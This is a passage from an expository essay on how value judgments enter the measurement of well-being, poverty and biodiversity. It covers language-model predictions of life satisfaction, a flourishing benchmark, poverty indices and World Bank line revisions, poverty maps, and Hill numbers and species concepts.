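One reply is that comparing instruments can reveal serious faults. Killingsworth and Kahneman compared the Gallup questions with a better instrument and found that the questions measured unhappiness, without needing a theory of the good life. Another is that philosophers disagree, so testing against their theories would give no clear result, whereas a correlation is the same for everyone. Alexandrova answers that philosophers disagree mostly about why certain things are good for people, and much less about which things are. Hardly anyone denies, for instance, that unaccompanied refugee children need safety, food and care.

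She seems to be right that validation has limits, and the psychologists that it is useful. The income papers show both. Comparing instruments revealed the ceiling in the yes-or-no questions but did not settle whether feelings or ladder ratings should count as well-being.

### Language models that predict life satisfaction

Surveys are expensive, and some countries have few of them, so researchers have asked whether a language model could guess the answers. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this on the World Values Survey, using 1,000 people from each of 64 countries. They described each person to four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B), giving age, income, health, country and other details, and asked how satisfied that person was with life from 0 to 10. They compared the models with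 an ordinary regression, which had learned from 80% of the sample. The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual answer:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷ_i − y_i|.

The regression was off by 1.37 points on average. The language models were off by between 1.57 (GPT and Llama) and 1.80 (Gemma). The comparison favours the regression, since the researchers had fitted it to the same survey and hadn't trained the models for the task. The pattern of errors is more informative than their size:

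- **The least satisfied people.** All the models, and the regression too, did worst for people who answered 4 or below.
- **Differences between countries.** After adjusting for individual circumstances, the actual differences from the United States ran from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of zero. They missed how satisfied people are in Mexico and Colombia and how dissatisfied they are in Ethiopia and Iraq.
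- **What matters for satisfaction.** The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and too much to unemployment and poor health. All but Claude also gave too much weight to education.
- **Poorer countries.** For the most part, errors were larger where incomes were lower and fewer people used the internet.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how closely words are associated in text. To test this, they showed the models fabricated research papers in which, for example, listening to unicorn voices was associated with higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower satisfaction. They then asked the models to predict the life satisfaction of people with in-between habits the papers hadn't covered, such as befriending creatures that speak riddles. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually with the similarity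 of the wording, while Claude's barely moved. In another test, they told Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan countries than in most other regions. This reduced its errors there but also changed its predictions for countries the statement hadn't mentioned.

The weight on education may have another explanation, which the study didn't test. Many people would put education on an objective list of what makes a life good, so the models may partly have been judging how good a life sounds rather than how satisfied the person is with it.

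This study shows what could go wrong if an AI researcher filled gaps in its data with predictions. In less developed countries, the models underestimated how steeply satisfaction rises with income, so a team that used them instead of a survey to evaluate the cash grant in such a country would probably underestimate the grant's effect. These were small models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study can't show which definition of well-being a model would pick, because the researchers had already chosen the concept.

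### A benchmark in which faith is part of flourishing

Sometimes people use a definition of well-being to grade the models themselves. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, built a benchmark of 1,229 questions for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches. It covers seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. For each dimension a model gets three scores. One is for factual questions, one is for advice on that dimension as other language models judge it, and one is for how well its advice on other topics serves the dimension. The dimension score is the geometric mean of the three, and the overall score S is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores:

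S = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7).

A low score on any one dimension lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models once each and set 90 as the target, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72. Every model did worst on faith, where the average was 35 and o3 scored 43. The next lowest average was 56, for meaning.

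The seven scores for each model are public, so it is easy to work out what other definitions of flourishing would have given:

| Dimensions counted | o3 | Average scores of the 28 models, combined |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 72 | 60 |
| Without faith | 78 | 66 |
| Without faith and finances | 76 | 63 |

The model's answers are the same in every row. The top three models also stay in the same order because all of them did badly on faith, so the definition affects how far the models seem to be from the target much more than it affects which one is best. The formula for combining the scores matters less than the choice of which scores to include. An ordinary average of o3's seven scores would be 73, only a point or so higher.

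The last row matches a list that several researchers use. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, names health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. The list comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He requires that nearly everyone want each dimension, and want it for its own sake. He added finances in a longer version because money helps people keep flourishing. Hilliard and colleagues themselves explain that he regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a part of it.

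The main reason for adding faith was research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, that found that people with an active church life tend to do better on many other dimensions. If the finding is right and church life is the cause, then religion helps bring about flourishing, which supports VanderWeele's view. Counting faith as a component as well makes it partly true by definition that religious people flourish more. This makes it harder to meet Anderson's requirement that evidence be able to go against a hypothesis.

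Hilliard and colleagues argue more convincingly that for many believers, a relationship with God is central to what a good life is. A benchmark without faith would ignore this, and leaving faith out is a value judgment too. A desire theorist could count faith only for the people who care about it. The benchmark's overall score doesn't allow this, because faith always makes up a seventh of the calculation.

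The judges' instructions include further value judgments. Three of the 25 questions, worth 12 of the 32.5 available points, concern how far an answer refers to or agrees with the dimension's principles. Another rewards answers that "strongly encourage or persuade" the user to act in line with them. If a user asks how to find their way after losing their spiritual path, an answer that calmly sets out several options, including life without religion, will probably score lower than one that urges them to return to prayer. On factual questions about world religions, o3 got 74% right, so its score of 43 for faith is due more to how it gives advice than to a lack of factual knowledge.

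## Poverty

Measuring poverty requires value judgments, though it looks easier than measuring well-being because money already comes in numbers. Economists compare what each person earns or spends with a poverty line. Someone has to decide where to set that line, and the answer depends on what they think people are owed. They also have to decide whether someone far below the line should count for more than someone just below it.

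### What people are owed

A family in one of the grant districts might spend 110 a month per person, while basic needs cost 100 and the median person in the country spends 200.

On an absolute definition, people are poor only if they can't afford necessities such as food, clothing and shelter, so the family isn't poor. Those who prefer this definition think everyone is owed a minimum that doesn't depend on what their neighbours have.

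On a relative definition, people are poor if they fall too far behind what is usual in their society. Researchers often draw the line at half the median income, and the European Union draws it at 60%. Here 60% of the median is 120, so the family is poor. The definition rests on the view that people are owed a place in the ordinary life of their society, which costs more in a richer society. Oddly, a recession can reduce relative poverty. If the median fell to 180 and the family's income stayed the same, the line would fall to 108 and the family would no longer be poor.

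The Indian economist Amartya Sen thought both definitions were based on the wrong thing. Money matters because of what people can do with it, and the same amount of money lets different people do different things. If one of the children uses a wheelchair and the only school bus has steps, the family needs more than 110 a month to get all its children to school. For Sen, poverty is the lack of basic capabilities, meaning real opportunities to be well fed, go to school and so on, and those opportunities are what people are owed. He borrowed an example from Adam Smith, who had noticed that an eighteenth-century English labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Being able to appear in public without shame is the same capability everywhere, but it costs more in some places. Sen concluded that poverty is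 absolute in terms of capabilities and relative in terms of money. He declined to give a fixed list of capabilities, so researchers who follow him have to choose their own.

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, published since 2010 by the UN Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford, has ten indicators. The two for health (malnutrition and child deaths) and the two for schooling have a weight of 1/6 each, and the six for living standards, such as electricity and clean water, have a weight of 1/18 each. A household counts as poor if the weights of the things it lacks add up to at least 1/3. A household with a malnourished child and no electricity scores 1/6 + 1/18 = 0.22, so it isn't poor. If one of the children is also out of school, the score is 0.39 and the household is poor. The index implies that people are owed each of the ten things, and that plenty of one can't make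 up for a lack of another. The weights also imply that a malnourished child is exactly as bad as three missing living standards, which no survey could confirm.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Poverty Mapping* that each approach to poverty rests on a view of a good life and a just society, so different approaches can classify different people as poor. They also describe a participatory approach, in which people who live in poverty help to define it. In practice, most researchers and governments use a poverty line based on money.

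### Counting the poor, or measuring how poor they are

In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of poverty measures that differ in only one number:

P_a = (1/N) Σ ((z − y_i)/z)^a.

Here z is the poverty line, y_i is what person i earns or spends, and N is the size of the whole population. The sum includes only the poor. The fraction (z − y_i)/z is a poor person's shortfall as a share of the poverty line.

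The researcher chooses a. If a is 0, each poor person adds 1, and P_0 is the headcount rate, the share of people who are poor. If a is 1, each poor person adds their shortfall, which gives the poverty gap index. If a is 2, each adds the square of their shortfall, so someone twice as far below the line adds four times as much.

Suppose there are ten people and the poverty line is $3.00 a day. Three of them are poor, living on $1.00, $2.90 and $2.90 a day, and the government has $0.40 a day to give away.

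| How the $0.40 is spent | Headcount rate (a = 0) | Gap index (a = 1) | Squared-gap index (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before spending anything | 30% | 0.0733 | 0.0447 |
| $0.20 to each person at $2.90 | 10% | 0.0667 | 0.0444 |
| All $0.40 to the person at $1.00 | 30% | 0.0600 | 0.0287 |
| $0.10 to each person at $2.90, $0.20 to the person at $1.00 | 10% | 0.0600 | 0.0360 |

Raising the two people nearest the line to $3.10 cuts the headcount rate from 30% to 10% but the squared-gap index by only 0.5%. Giving the whole budget to the poorest person leaves the headcount rate unchanged and cuts the squared-gap index by about 36%. An AI researcher that compared these two programmes by headcount alone would recommend the first, which gives the poorest person nothing.

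The last row does well because the two people at $2.90 need only 10 cents each to reach the line. It matches the best headcount rate and the best gap index, since each cent given to someone below the line reduces the total shortfall by a cent, whoever receives it. Of the three measures, only the squared-gap index is better if everything goes to the poorest person instead. To choose between these two options, the government has to decide whether the difference between living on $1.20 and on $1.40 matters more than getting two people over the line. Choosing a value for a means taking a view on this, and more data about the ten people wouldn't settle it.

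Governments can't see what each household spends. Surveys that measure spending typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, so many programmes estimate who is poor from things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) examines how a government should hand out cash under these conditions. It uses household surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people to train algorithms that learn how much to pay each kind of household. Some algorithms minimise the headcount rate and others minimise the poverty gap.

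In theory, minimising the poverty headcount instead of the poverty gap could leave the poorest with less. Economists have long known that a government with perfect information would minimise the headcount by first paying the "richest poor", those just below the poverty line. The paper proves that this can still happen when officials have only imperfect information about who is poor. Minimising the gap always gives at least as much to poorer groups as to richer ones.

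Reducing the headcount rate and reducing the poverty gap hardly conflicted in practice. The algorithms that aimed directly at the headcount rate were no cheaper at reducing it than those that aimed at the gap. The gap-minimising policy would cut extreme poverty in these countries from 13% to 1% for $211 billion a year. One likely reason that aiming at the headcount didn't help is that clues such as roof material can't identify people just below the poverty line, at $2.90 a day. It also requires estimates that are harder to learn from survey data. The lack of conflict is reassuring for governments that use such clues to decide who gets cash. It is less reassuring for anyone evaluating a programme afterwards, because a programme that happened to help people near the line will still look better on the headcount.

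### From $2.15 to $3.00

The best-known poverty line is the World Bank's international poverty line, which defines extreme poverty. In June 2025 the Bank raised it from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. According to the World Bank (2025), its count of extremely poor people in 2022 then rose from 713 to 838 million, or from 9.0% to 10.5% of the world's population. The rate rose from 37.0% to 45.5% in Sub-Saharan Africa but fell from 9.7% to 7.3% in South Asia. Raising the line can't lower a poverty rate by itself, and both sets of figures describe the same year, so another part of the measurement must also have changed.

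The Bank changed three things at once:

- **Prices.** The Bank expresses incomes in international dollars, which are meant to buy as much in any country as a US dollar buys in the United States. It moved from 2017 to 2021 prices. US prices had risen by about 11%, so a line of $2.15 would have had to become $2.38 just to keep its value. The new price data also showed that living costs in low-income countries were lower than economists had thought, which made people there look less poor.
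- **Surveys.** The most important new survey came from India. It found more spending than earlier surveys, partly because it asked about spending differently.
- **National lines.** The Bank takes the poverty lines that low-income countries set for themselves, converts them to international dollars and uses the median. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains that the median of the 23 available lines was Burkina Faso's, at $3.04, which the Bank rounded to $3.00.

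Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) makes it possible to separate the effect of the higher line from the effect of the new data, with figures for 2024:

| Data | Line | People in extreme poverty in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Old | $2.15 | About 690 million |
| New | $2.38 (the old line plus inflation) | About 540 million |
| New | $3.00 | 817 million |

The new surveys and prices lowered the count by about 150 million people, and raising the line by more than inflation added about 280 million. Most of that rise in the line came from the national lines, and a smaller part came from the new prices and from changes in which countries count as low-income. The national lines therefore had the largest effect, and they are also the part of the calculation that depends most directly on judgments about what people need.

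India's poverty estimates depend heavily on how surveys ask about spending. The country's older surveys asked households what they had bought in the past 30 days, whether milk or a television. The new one asks about the past seven days for some foods, such as milk and eggs, and about the past year for rare purchases. People remember a week's milk purchases better than a month's. When India tried both methods in 2011–12, households reported 12% more spending in the countryside and 10% more in towns under the new questions. Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* reports that this change alone reduced the country's estimated extreme poverty rate for that year from 23% to 16%, at 2017 prices.

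Better survey questions are a matter of measurement, and people can prefer them without agreeing on what poverty is. But the World Bank also had to decide which spending makes a household better off. It left out hospital bills, jewellery, rent and durable goods such as televisions, and it counted free food and school uniforms at their market price. Leaving out hospital bills is sensible, since a family that sells its cow to pay for an operation spends more but is hardly better off. This is still a judgment about what is good for the family, and it affects which families fall below the poverty line. Economists still disagree about the Bank's estimate that poverty in India, at the $3.00 line, fell from 27.12% to 5.25% between 2011–12 and 2022–23. The India Forum's *What Lies Behind the World Bank’s Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* is one critique of it.

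World Bank economists say that the $3.00 international poverty line doesn't reflect "rising ambitions", or a more generous idea of poverty. According to them, several poor countries, mostly in West Africa, improved their surveys and found that households spent more than previously known. Those countries then raised their national lines to match, so the new lines covered much the same basic needs as the old ones. This is a good defence of each national line, but a weaker defence of the international line, which the Bank also applies to countries that still use older surveys. Two families with the same standard of living could fall on opposite sides of that line because one was asked better survey questions. The Bank also acknowledges that its lines for middle-income countries, now $4.20 and $8.30, partly reflect rising standards of what it means to be poor.

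The choice of poverty line affects the estimated cost of reducing poverty as well as the headline poverty rate. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* finds that reducing the poverty rate to 1% costs 64% more with a line of $3.00 a day than with one of $2.15.

The Bank hasn't changed the line since, but it keeps revising the count. In June 2025 its figure for 2024 was 817 million. By March 2026, after new surveys from Nigeria and Pakistan, the World Bank (2026) put it at 847 million. In September the Bank reduced it to 824 million, mainly because a new South Asian survey replaced an extrapolation. These revisions are small compared with the effect of changing the line. Whenever the Bank changes its prices and lines, it also recalculates its older figures, and it still publishes a series at 2017 prices, so a researcher can compare years safely by taking them all from one release. An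 AI researcher that took 2015 from an old download and 2022 from a new one might report a rise in poverty that never happened.

### A poverty map of Sri Lanka

Surveys are too small to show which villages are poorest, so researchers train models to estimate poverty from satellite images and phone records. These models have to learn from places where somebody has already measured poverty, so their estimates can only be as good as that measure.

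Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, tested such maps for Sri Lanka, using data from 2012 and 2013. The country has 13,985 Grama Niladhari divisions, its smallest administrative units. The census doesn't record spending, so the researchers built an asset index, starting with 109 census variables on things like housing, sanitation and possessions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of variables that differs most from place to place. They counted the divisions that scored below a cut-off, about 14%, as poor, and trained models to identify them from phone and satellite data.

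The weights in such an index come from statistics, not from anybody's view of what matters. A toilet gets a large weight if people who have one also tend to have other things on the list. Whoever uses the index still treats variation between places as a good guide to how much each thing matters in people's lives, which it might not be. So the index may only look more neutral than the Multidimensional Poverty Index, where somebody had to decide how much a malnourished child counts.

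The best models reproduced the index well. In tests on whole sub-districts held out from training, they found 83% of the poorest quarter of units. Ranking units by darkness at night found 45%, and choosing at random would find 25%.

The asset index itself was the bigger problem. Algama and colleagues compared it with official estimates of consumption poverty, which cover the 331 sub-districts that contain these units. Of the 25 sub-districts that were poorest by consumption, the index placed only 17 among its own poorest 25, missing nearly a third. The best models found 86% of the 25 sub-districts that were poorest by assets. A model that did this for the whole country would pick about 21 of the index's poorest 25. Between 13 and 21 of the model's 25 picks could also be among the poorest by consumption, depending on whether its mistakes cancelled out the index's mistakes or added to them.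 Algama and colleagues didn't test the models against consumption, and they warn against combining the figures into a single accuracy.

All 1,925 units below the cut-off were rural, plausibly because city households have electricity and piped water even when they can't afford enough food. Algama and colleagues reject the conclusion that Sri Lanka has no poor urban neighbourhoods, and say that targeting in cities needs a measure that captures deprivation there.

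Neither measure is always better. Assets build up over years, while consumption shows how people are living now, so a family that has just lost its income may still own a solid house and a television. A government planning sewers might prefer the asset index, and one sending emergency cash would probably do better with consumption. The consumption figures, like the asset index, are estimates, and they partly use the same census. Algama and colleagues suggest using the maps to decide where to send survey teams, and say that a low score alone should never exclude a household from help. A researcher who downloads the finished map can easily miss these limitations, and AI agents may be especially likely to because they tend to use whatever measure is convenient.

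### When the choice of line stops mattering

People who disagree about where to set the poverty line can sometimes still agree about which of two populations is poorer. For each population, a curve F(z) shows the share of people below each possible line z. If one population's curve is never above the other's between $2 and $10, its headcount rate is no higher at any line in that range. Economists call this poverty dominance, and Anthony Atkinson set out the conditions for it in 1987.

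It can cover the gap and squared-gap indices as well. For any a above 0, the formula for P_a can be rewritten, using integration by parts, as

P_a(z) = (a / z^a) ∫₀^z (z − y)^(a−1) F(y) dy.

The factors in front of F(y) are positive and the same for both populations. So if one population's curve is never above the other's from zero up to the highest reasonable line, that population has no more poverty than the other at any line in the range, for every a. The comparison has to start from zero because the gap indices depend on how people far below the line are doing.

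If the curves cross, the headcount ranking depends on the line, but the other indices may still agree. With a = 1, the integral is just the area under the curve up to z. If one population has no more area than the other at every line, its gap index is never higher, and neither is its squared-gap index. The example with ten people works like this. Compare giving $0.20 to each person at $2.90 with giving all $0.40 to the poorest, and assume that the other seven people have well over $3.10:

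| Line | Poor if the two at $2.90 get the money | Poor if the poorest person gets it |
|---|---|---|
| $1.20 | 1 | 0 |
| $2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| $3.00 | 1 | 3 |
| $3.50 | 3 | 3 |

The headcount ranking changes between poverty lines of $1.20 and $3.00. But giving everything to the poorest person produces a gap index and a squared-gap index at least as low as the other programme's at every line. Someone who cares about how poor people are, not only how many are poor, can therefore choose between the two programmes without choosing a line.

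The World Bank estimates that 1.5 billion people escaped extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022 at the $3.00 line, and about 1.3 billion at the old one, so the decline doesn't depend on which of these two lines is used. At $8.30, the share of people in poverty also fell, from roughly 70% to under half. But the world's population grew by about half over the same period, and the number of people below $8.30 rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.8 billion. Dominance concerns only shares, so it can't be used to decide whether the share or the number matters.

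More recent trends do depend on the poverty line. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that the share of people below $3.00 hasn't changed since 2019. Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026) reports that poverty at $4.20 and $8.30 kept falling at its earlier pace. The claim that progress against poverty has stalled is therefore true of the poorest tenth of the world but misleading about people somewhat better off. The line also affects where poverty seems to be concentrated. At $3.00, 73% of the world's poor in 2025 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa and 12% in South Asia. At $8.30, about a third lived in Sub-Saharan Africa and 41% in South Asia.

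Someone still has to decide which poverty lines are reasonable. National lines run from about $1.50 a day in the poorest countries to more than $40 in Norway. A post on GlobalDev argues for an upper line of at least $21.50, on the grounds that extra money matters much less to people above it. The wider the range, the more likely the curves are to cross somewhere. But agreeing on a range is easier than agreeing on a single line, and a program can calculate the headcount at 200 lines almost as quickly as at one. In small samples, two curves that lie close together may cross only by chance.

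Dominance in money doesn't settle whether money is the right thing to measure. A district could have less poverty than its neighbour at every spending line and still have more children out of school. Dominance also requires the same line for both populations, so it can't settle comparisons of relative poverty, where the line moves with each population's median.

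## Biodiversity

The Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, defines biodiversity as variability among living organisms, including diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems. Biodiversity in this sense is too broad to measure directly. But conservation agencies can't protect everything, and they usually want a number to decide which places to protect first. Ecologists have proposed dozens of formulas, which often give conflicting results.

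### Hill numbers

Suppose an agency can protect one of two sites. Site A has ten species, one with 91% of the individuals and nine with 1% each. Site B has five species with 20% each. Ecologists often compare such sites using Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ only in one parameter, q:

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Here p_i is the share of individuals that belong to species i, and the sum covers every species present. The formula is undefined at q = 1, so ecologists use its limit as q approaches 1, exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

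| q | Site A | Site B | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | The number of species, however rare each one is |
| 1 | 1.65 | 5 | Each species in proportion to its share |
| 2 | 1.21 | 5 | Mostly the common species |
| Infinity | 1.10 | 5 | Only the commonest species |

The results are effective numbers of species, so a score of 1.21 means a site is about as diverse as one with 1.21 equally common species. At q = 2, the sum for site A is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829, which is also the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species. Dividing 1 by 0.829 gives 1.21.

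Site A is more diverse when q is below about 0.33, and site B is more diverse when q is above it. Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, call q a "viewpoint parameter". An agency that wants to prevent extinctions has a reason to choose q = 0, because site A has more species to lose. An agency that cares about how the ecosystem functions might choose a higher q, since its functioning probably depends mostly on the common species. Leinster and Meckes point out that people would still disagree about this even if they had complete information about both sites.

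In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the diversity score for every value of q. If one site's curve is never below the other's, the sites can be ranked without choosing a q, as with poverty lines. The curves for A and B cross, so ranking them requires choosing one.

Hill numbers also depend only on shares. If half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity by these measures stays the same.

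### Related species

Hill numbers count any two species as having nothing in common. Six species of barnacle therefore score the same as six wildly different animals, if their shares are the same. Leinster and Cobbold correct this by giving each pair of species a similarity Z_ij between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). At q = 2 the measure becomes

D = 1 / Σ p_i Z_ij p_j,

where the sum runs over all pairs, including each species with itself. Take a pond with equal numbers of two frog species and one newt species, and suppose that the frogs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to the newts. The ordinary Hill number is 3, but this one is 1.96, or about two species. Someone has to decide whether "similar" refers to genes, body shape or role in the ecosystem.

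Phylogenetic diversity measures evolutionary history instead. It is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species to the root of their evolutionary tree:

PD = Σ ℓ(e),

where ℓ(e) is the length of branch e, often in millions of years. In an example from Frohn and Manson (2025), in *On properties driving diversity index selection*, one set of four species has a phylogenetic diversity of 15.83. Swapping one species for a more distant relative raises it to 18.33, although the number of species is still four. The platypus adds a lot to most sets of mammals on this measure, since the lineage it shares with the echidnas split from that of all other living mammals about 166 million years ago.

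Different measures of biodiversity can rank the same places differently. *What Should Conservation Aim For?* (Davis 2024) compares coral reefs around Australia's Keppel Bay Islands. Humpy Island has the most species but ranks third for taxonomic distinctness, a stand-in for phylogenetic diversity. Pelican Island ranks first despite having the fewest species, because its warm, murky water suits corals from a genus that the other reefs lack. Davis also describes a study of Amazonian trees in which the central Amazon had the greatest total branch length on the evolutionary tree, mainly because it had the most species. After the researchers adjusted for the number of species, the western Amazon ranked higher.

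Phylogenetic diversity is also only a rough guide to functional diversity, the variety of things that organisms do. Davis cites a study by Mazel and colleagues, who found that choosing species for maximum phylogenetic diversity captured 18% more functional diversity on average than choosing at random, but less in over a third of comparisons.

### Is biodiversity thick?

One argument for calling biodiversity a thick concept is that conservation biology, the field that popularized the word, treats diversity as good. In 1985 the biologist Michael Soulé listed "diversity of organisms is good" among the field's basic postulates in a founding paper. Davis compares biodiversity's role in conservation to health's role in medicine, saying that each is good by definition but that other goods can outweigh it.

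The philosopher Sahotra Sarkar holds that we have to decide what deserves conservation before we can say what biodiversity is. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are becoming more varied, but he doubts that their diversity merits conservation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity*, he does count sacred groves and the monarch butterfly's migration route as biodiversity.

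Christopher Lean, by contrast, argues that biological variety exists whether or not anybody values it, and that some measures capture it better than others. He prefers phylogenetic diversity because all living things have DNA, which lets biologists compare any two of them, and because places that are diverse on other measures tend to be diverse on this one. He treats the value of biodiversity as a separate question. Keeping a wide range of species is prudent because nobody knows which ones people will need in future. This is called the option value of biodiversity.

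Davis replies that the reefs and the Amazon show how often the measures conflict, and that appealing to option value is itself a value judgment in favour of one measure. Someone who cared more about pollinating this year's crops could reasonably choose another. But he also rejects Sarkar's view, because biodiversity should be able to give people a reason to conserve something. If it just meant "what we should conserve", then "protect this forest because of its biodiversity" would mean "protect this forest because we should protect it".

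Whether biodiversity is a thick concept depends on the definition. It is a family of descriptive measures that people choose for evaluative reasons, so it fits Anderson's definition, much as obesity does. In the stricter sense used in metaethics, it is probably not thick, because "Site A has a Hill number of 1.21" is plain description, and "whether or not it's a good thing, this swamp is very biodiverse" sounds acceptable.

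Readers will still take a rise in biodiversity as good news, which gives influence to whoever picks the measure. Elliott (2020), in *Framing conservation*, describes the worry that if everyone assumes biodiversity is worth protecting, the scientists who decide how to measure it also decide which parts of nature get priority.

### What counts as a species

Even the simplest measure of biodiversity, the number of species, requires deciding where one species ends and the next begins. For many years the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, assessed African elephants as a single species and classed it as vulnerable. In 2021 it recognised two species and put both in more serious categories, the forest elephant as critically endangered and the savanna elephant as endangered.

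The biological evidence for splitting African elephants into two species was strong. Lewens reports that the two differ genetically about as much as mammoths and Asian elephants did. They also differ in height, weight and the time between pregnancies, and seldom interbreed. Conservationists welcomed the decision, hoping it would lead to more protection. Lewens notes that this doesn't show that the hope influenced the decision. But a researcher who compares the number of endangered species before and after 2021 should know that part of any increase comes from reclassification.

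Biologists also disagree about what a species is. On the biological species concept, two animals belong to the same species if they can breed successfully with each other. On the diagnostic phylogenetic concept, a species is the smallest group that shares a line of descent and that biologists can tell apart from other such groups. In the 2012 paper that Lewens uses to challenge Douglas's ban on values as evidence, Richard Frankham and colleagues argue that the biological concept serves conservation better. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

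1. As human populations grow, they break up the habitats of other species and leave small, isolated populations.
2. In small populations, chance changes in genes accumulate quickly. Biologists can soon tell such populations apart, even if their members could still interbreed.
3. The diagnostic concept may then class each population as a species, which discourages conservationists from bringing in mates from elsewhere.
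4. Without new mates, close relatives breed with each other and their offspring become less healthy.
5. Lumping too many populations together carries the opposite risk, because parents adapted to very different environments may have offspring that suit neither.
6. The biological concept avoids both dangers better than the diagnostic one.

Most of these steps can be tested in ordinary ways. Biologists can check how fast isolated populations diverge and how their offspring fare. Step 3 is the weakest because it depends on a rule against crossing species, and conservationists could relax that rule instead of changing the definition.

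Classifying animals as separate species can affect conservation in different ways. Davis describes a proposal to split the tiger into three species, which critics say would add to the burden on conservationists who already struggle to protect one. In the United States, business leaders and politicians who opposed protecting the Alabama sturgeon tried to prove in court that it was only a population of the common shovelnose sturgeon. The two can probably interbreed, so the biological species concept might have supported their case, but a genetic analysis showed that the Alabama sturgeon had long evolved separately.

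Whether taxonomists split a species matters less when the diversity measure accounts for similarity between species. If they split one of site B's five species into two equal halves, richness rises from 5 to 6 and the Hill number at q = 2 from 5 to 5.56. If the halves have a similarity of 0.95, the similarity-based measure rises only to 5.03.

### Non-native species

Biologists also disagree about whether to count species that people have introduced. Schlaepfer (2018), in *Do non-native species contribute to biodiversity?*, argues that the treaty's definition does not exclude them, and that they can make up half or more of the species in some cities and on some islands. Most of the indicators he reviewed leave them out. The European common birds indicator excludes them as "an unnatural component that doesn't contribute to the quality of the avifauna", which is openly a value judgment. The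 Living Planet Index includes them, but only 286 of its 18,427 populations are non-native.

The Biodiversity Intactness Index, which compares places with an undisturbed state, rises by 10% if researchers assume that newly arrived species fill the same ecological roles as native ones.

Pauchard, Meyerson and colleagues (2018) replied to Schlaepfer in *Biodiversity assessments*. Schlaepfer (2018), in *On the importance of monitoring and valuing all forms of biodiversity*, summarises their claim as being that giving non-native species conservation value could hinder efforts to keep new ones out. That is a reason to worry about the effects of counting these species towards biodiversity, but it doesn't show that they aren't part of the variety of life. Schlaepfer answers that policymakers need the complete picture, including the benefits of some non-native species.

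Lean gives a better reason for caution, which Davis discusses. Suppose two islands each have ten species found nowhere else. Five common mainland species reach both islands, and two native species die out on each. Each island now has 13 species, but the world has lost four. *The impacts of biological invasions* uses the term "pseudo-richness" for local gains that can hide ecological decline. Native species may also take a long time to die out, so an early count can be higher than a later one.

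More data can show how many native species a non-native one will eliminate, but not how to weigh a lost island bird against a useful newcomer, such as the goldenrod that feeds insects near Geneva while displacing native plants. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* argues that even judging whether a newcomer's overall effect is negative depends on which functions, habitats and time frames researchers choose. Schlaepfer's most practical suggestion is to label indicators that exclude non-native species "native biodiversity", which is easy to do and which people on both sides could accept.

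### AI in conservation

*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) divides the uses of AI in sustainability research into collecting data, making predictions and helping with decisions. Google DeepMind helped to fund the report. In conservation, some models identify animals in photos from automatic cameras and in sound recordings. Others predict which species live in places that nobody has surveyed.

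A model that sorts photographs can normally use only the labels its developers gave it. If it has one label for African elephants, its output can't show how forest elephants are doing. Its mistakes also affect some measures more than others. Suppose a camera takes 200 photographs of each of site B's five species, and the model labels ten of the 1,000 as belonging to five species that don't live there. Richness doubles from 5 to 10, while the Hill number at q = 2 rises only from 5 to 5.10. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) calls richness the most common measure in both ecology and the media, so an AI researcher would probably report it, though this is an inference from convention rather than an experimental result.

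Conservation planners also use algorithms to choose which areas or species to protect. Such an algorithm needs an objective function, a formula whose value it tries to maximize, and this formula determines what the algorithm counts as diversity. Frohn and Manson study a version of this problem in which a funder can support only a fixed number of species. Their method is mathematical and doesn't use a trained AI system, but an AI planner would also need an objective.

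The funder could look for the set with the greatest phylogenetic diversity. Or it could give every species its own score and pick the highest. One common score, the Fair Proportion index, divides the length of each branch equally among the species that descend from it. The two approaches can lead to different choices, as an invented tree of eight species shows:

- **Two old relatives.** They share a branch of 16 million years and then have 4 million each of their own. Each scores 4 + 16/2 = 12.
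- **Six other species.** They share a branch of 12 million years and then have 8 million each of their own. Each scores 8 + 12/6 = 10.

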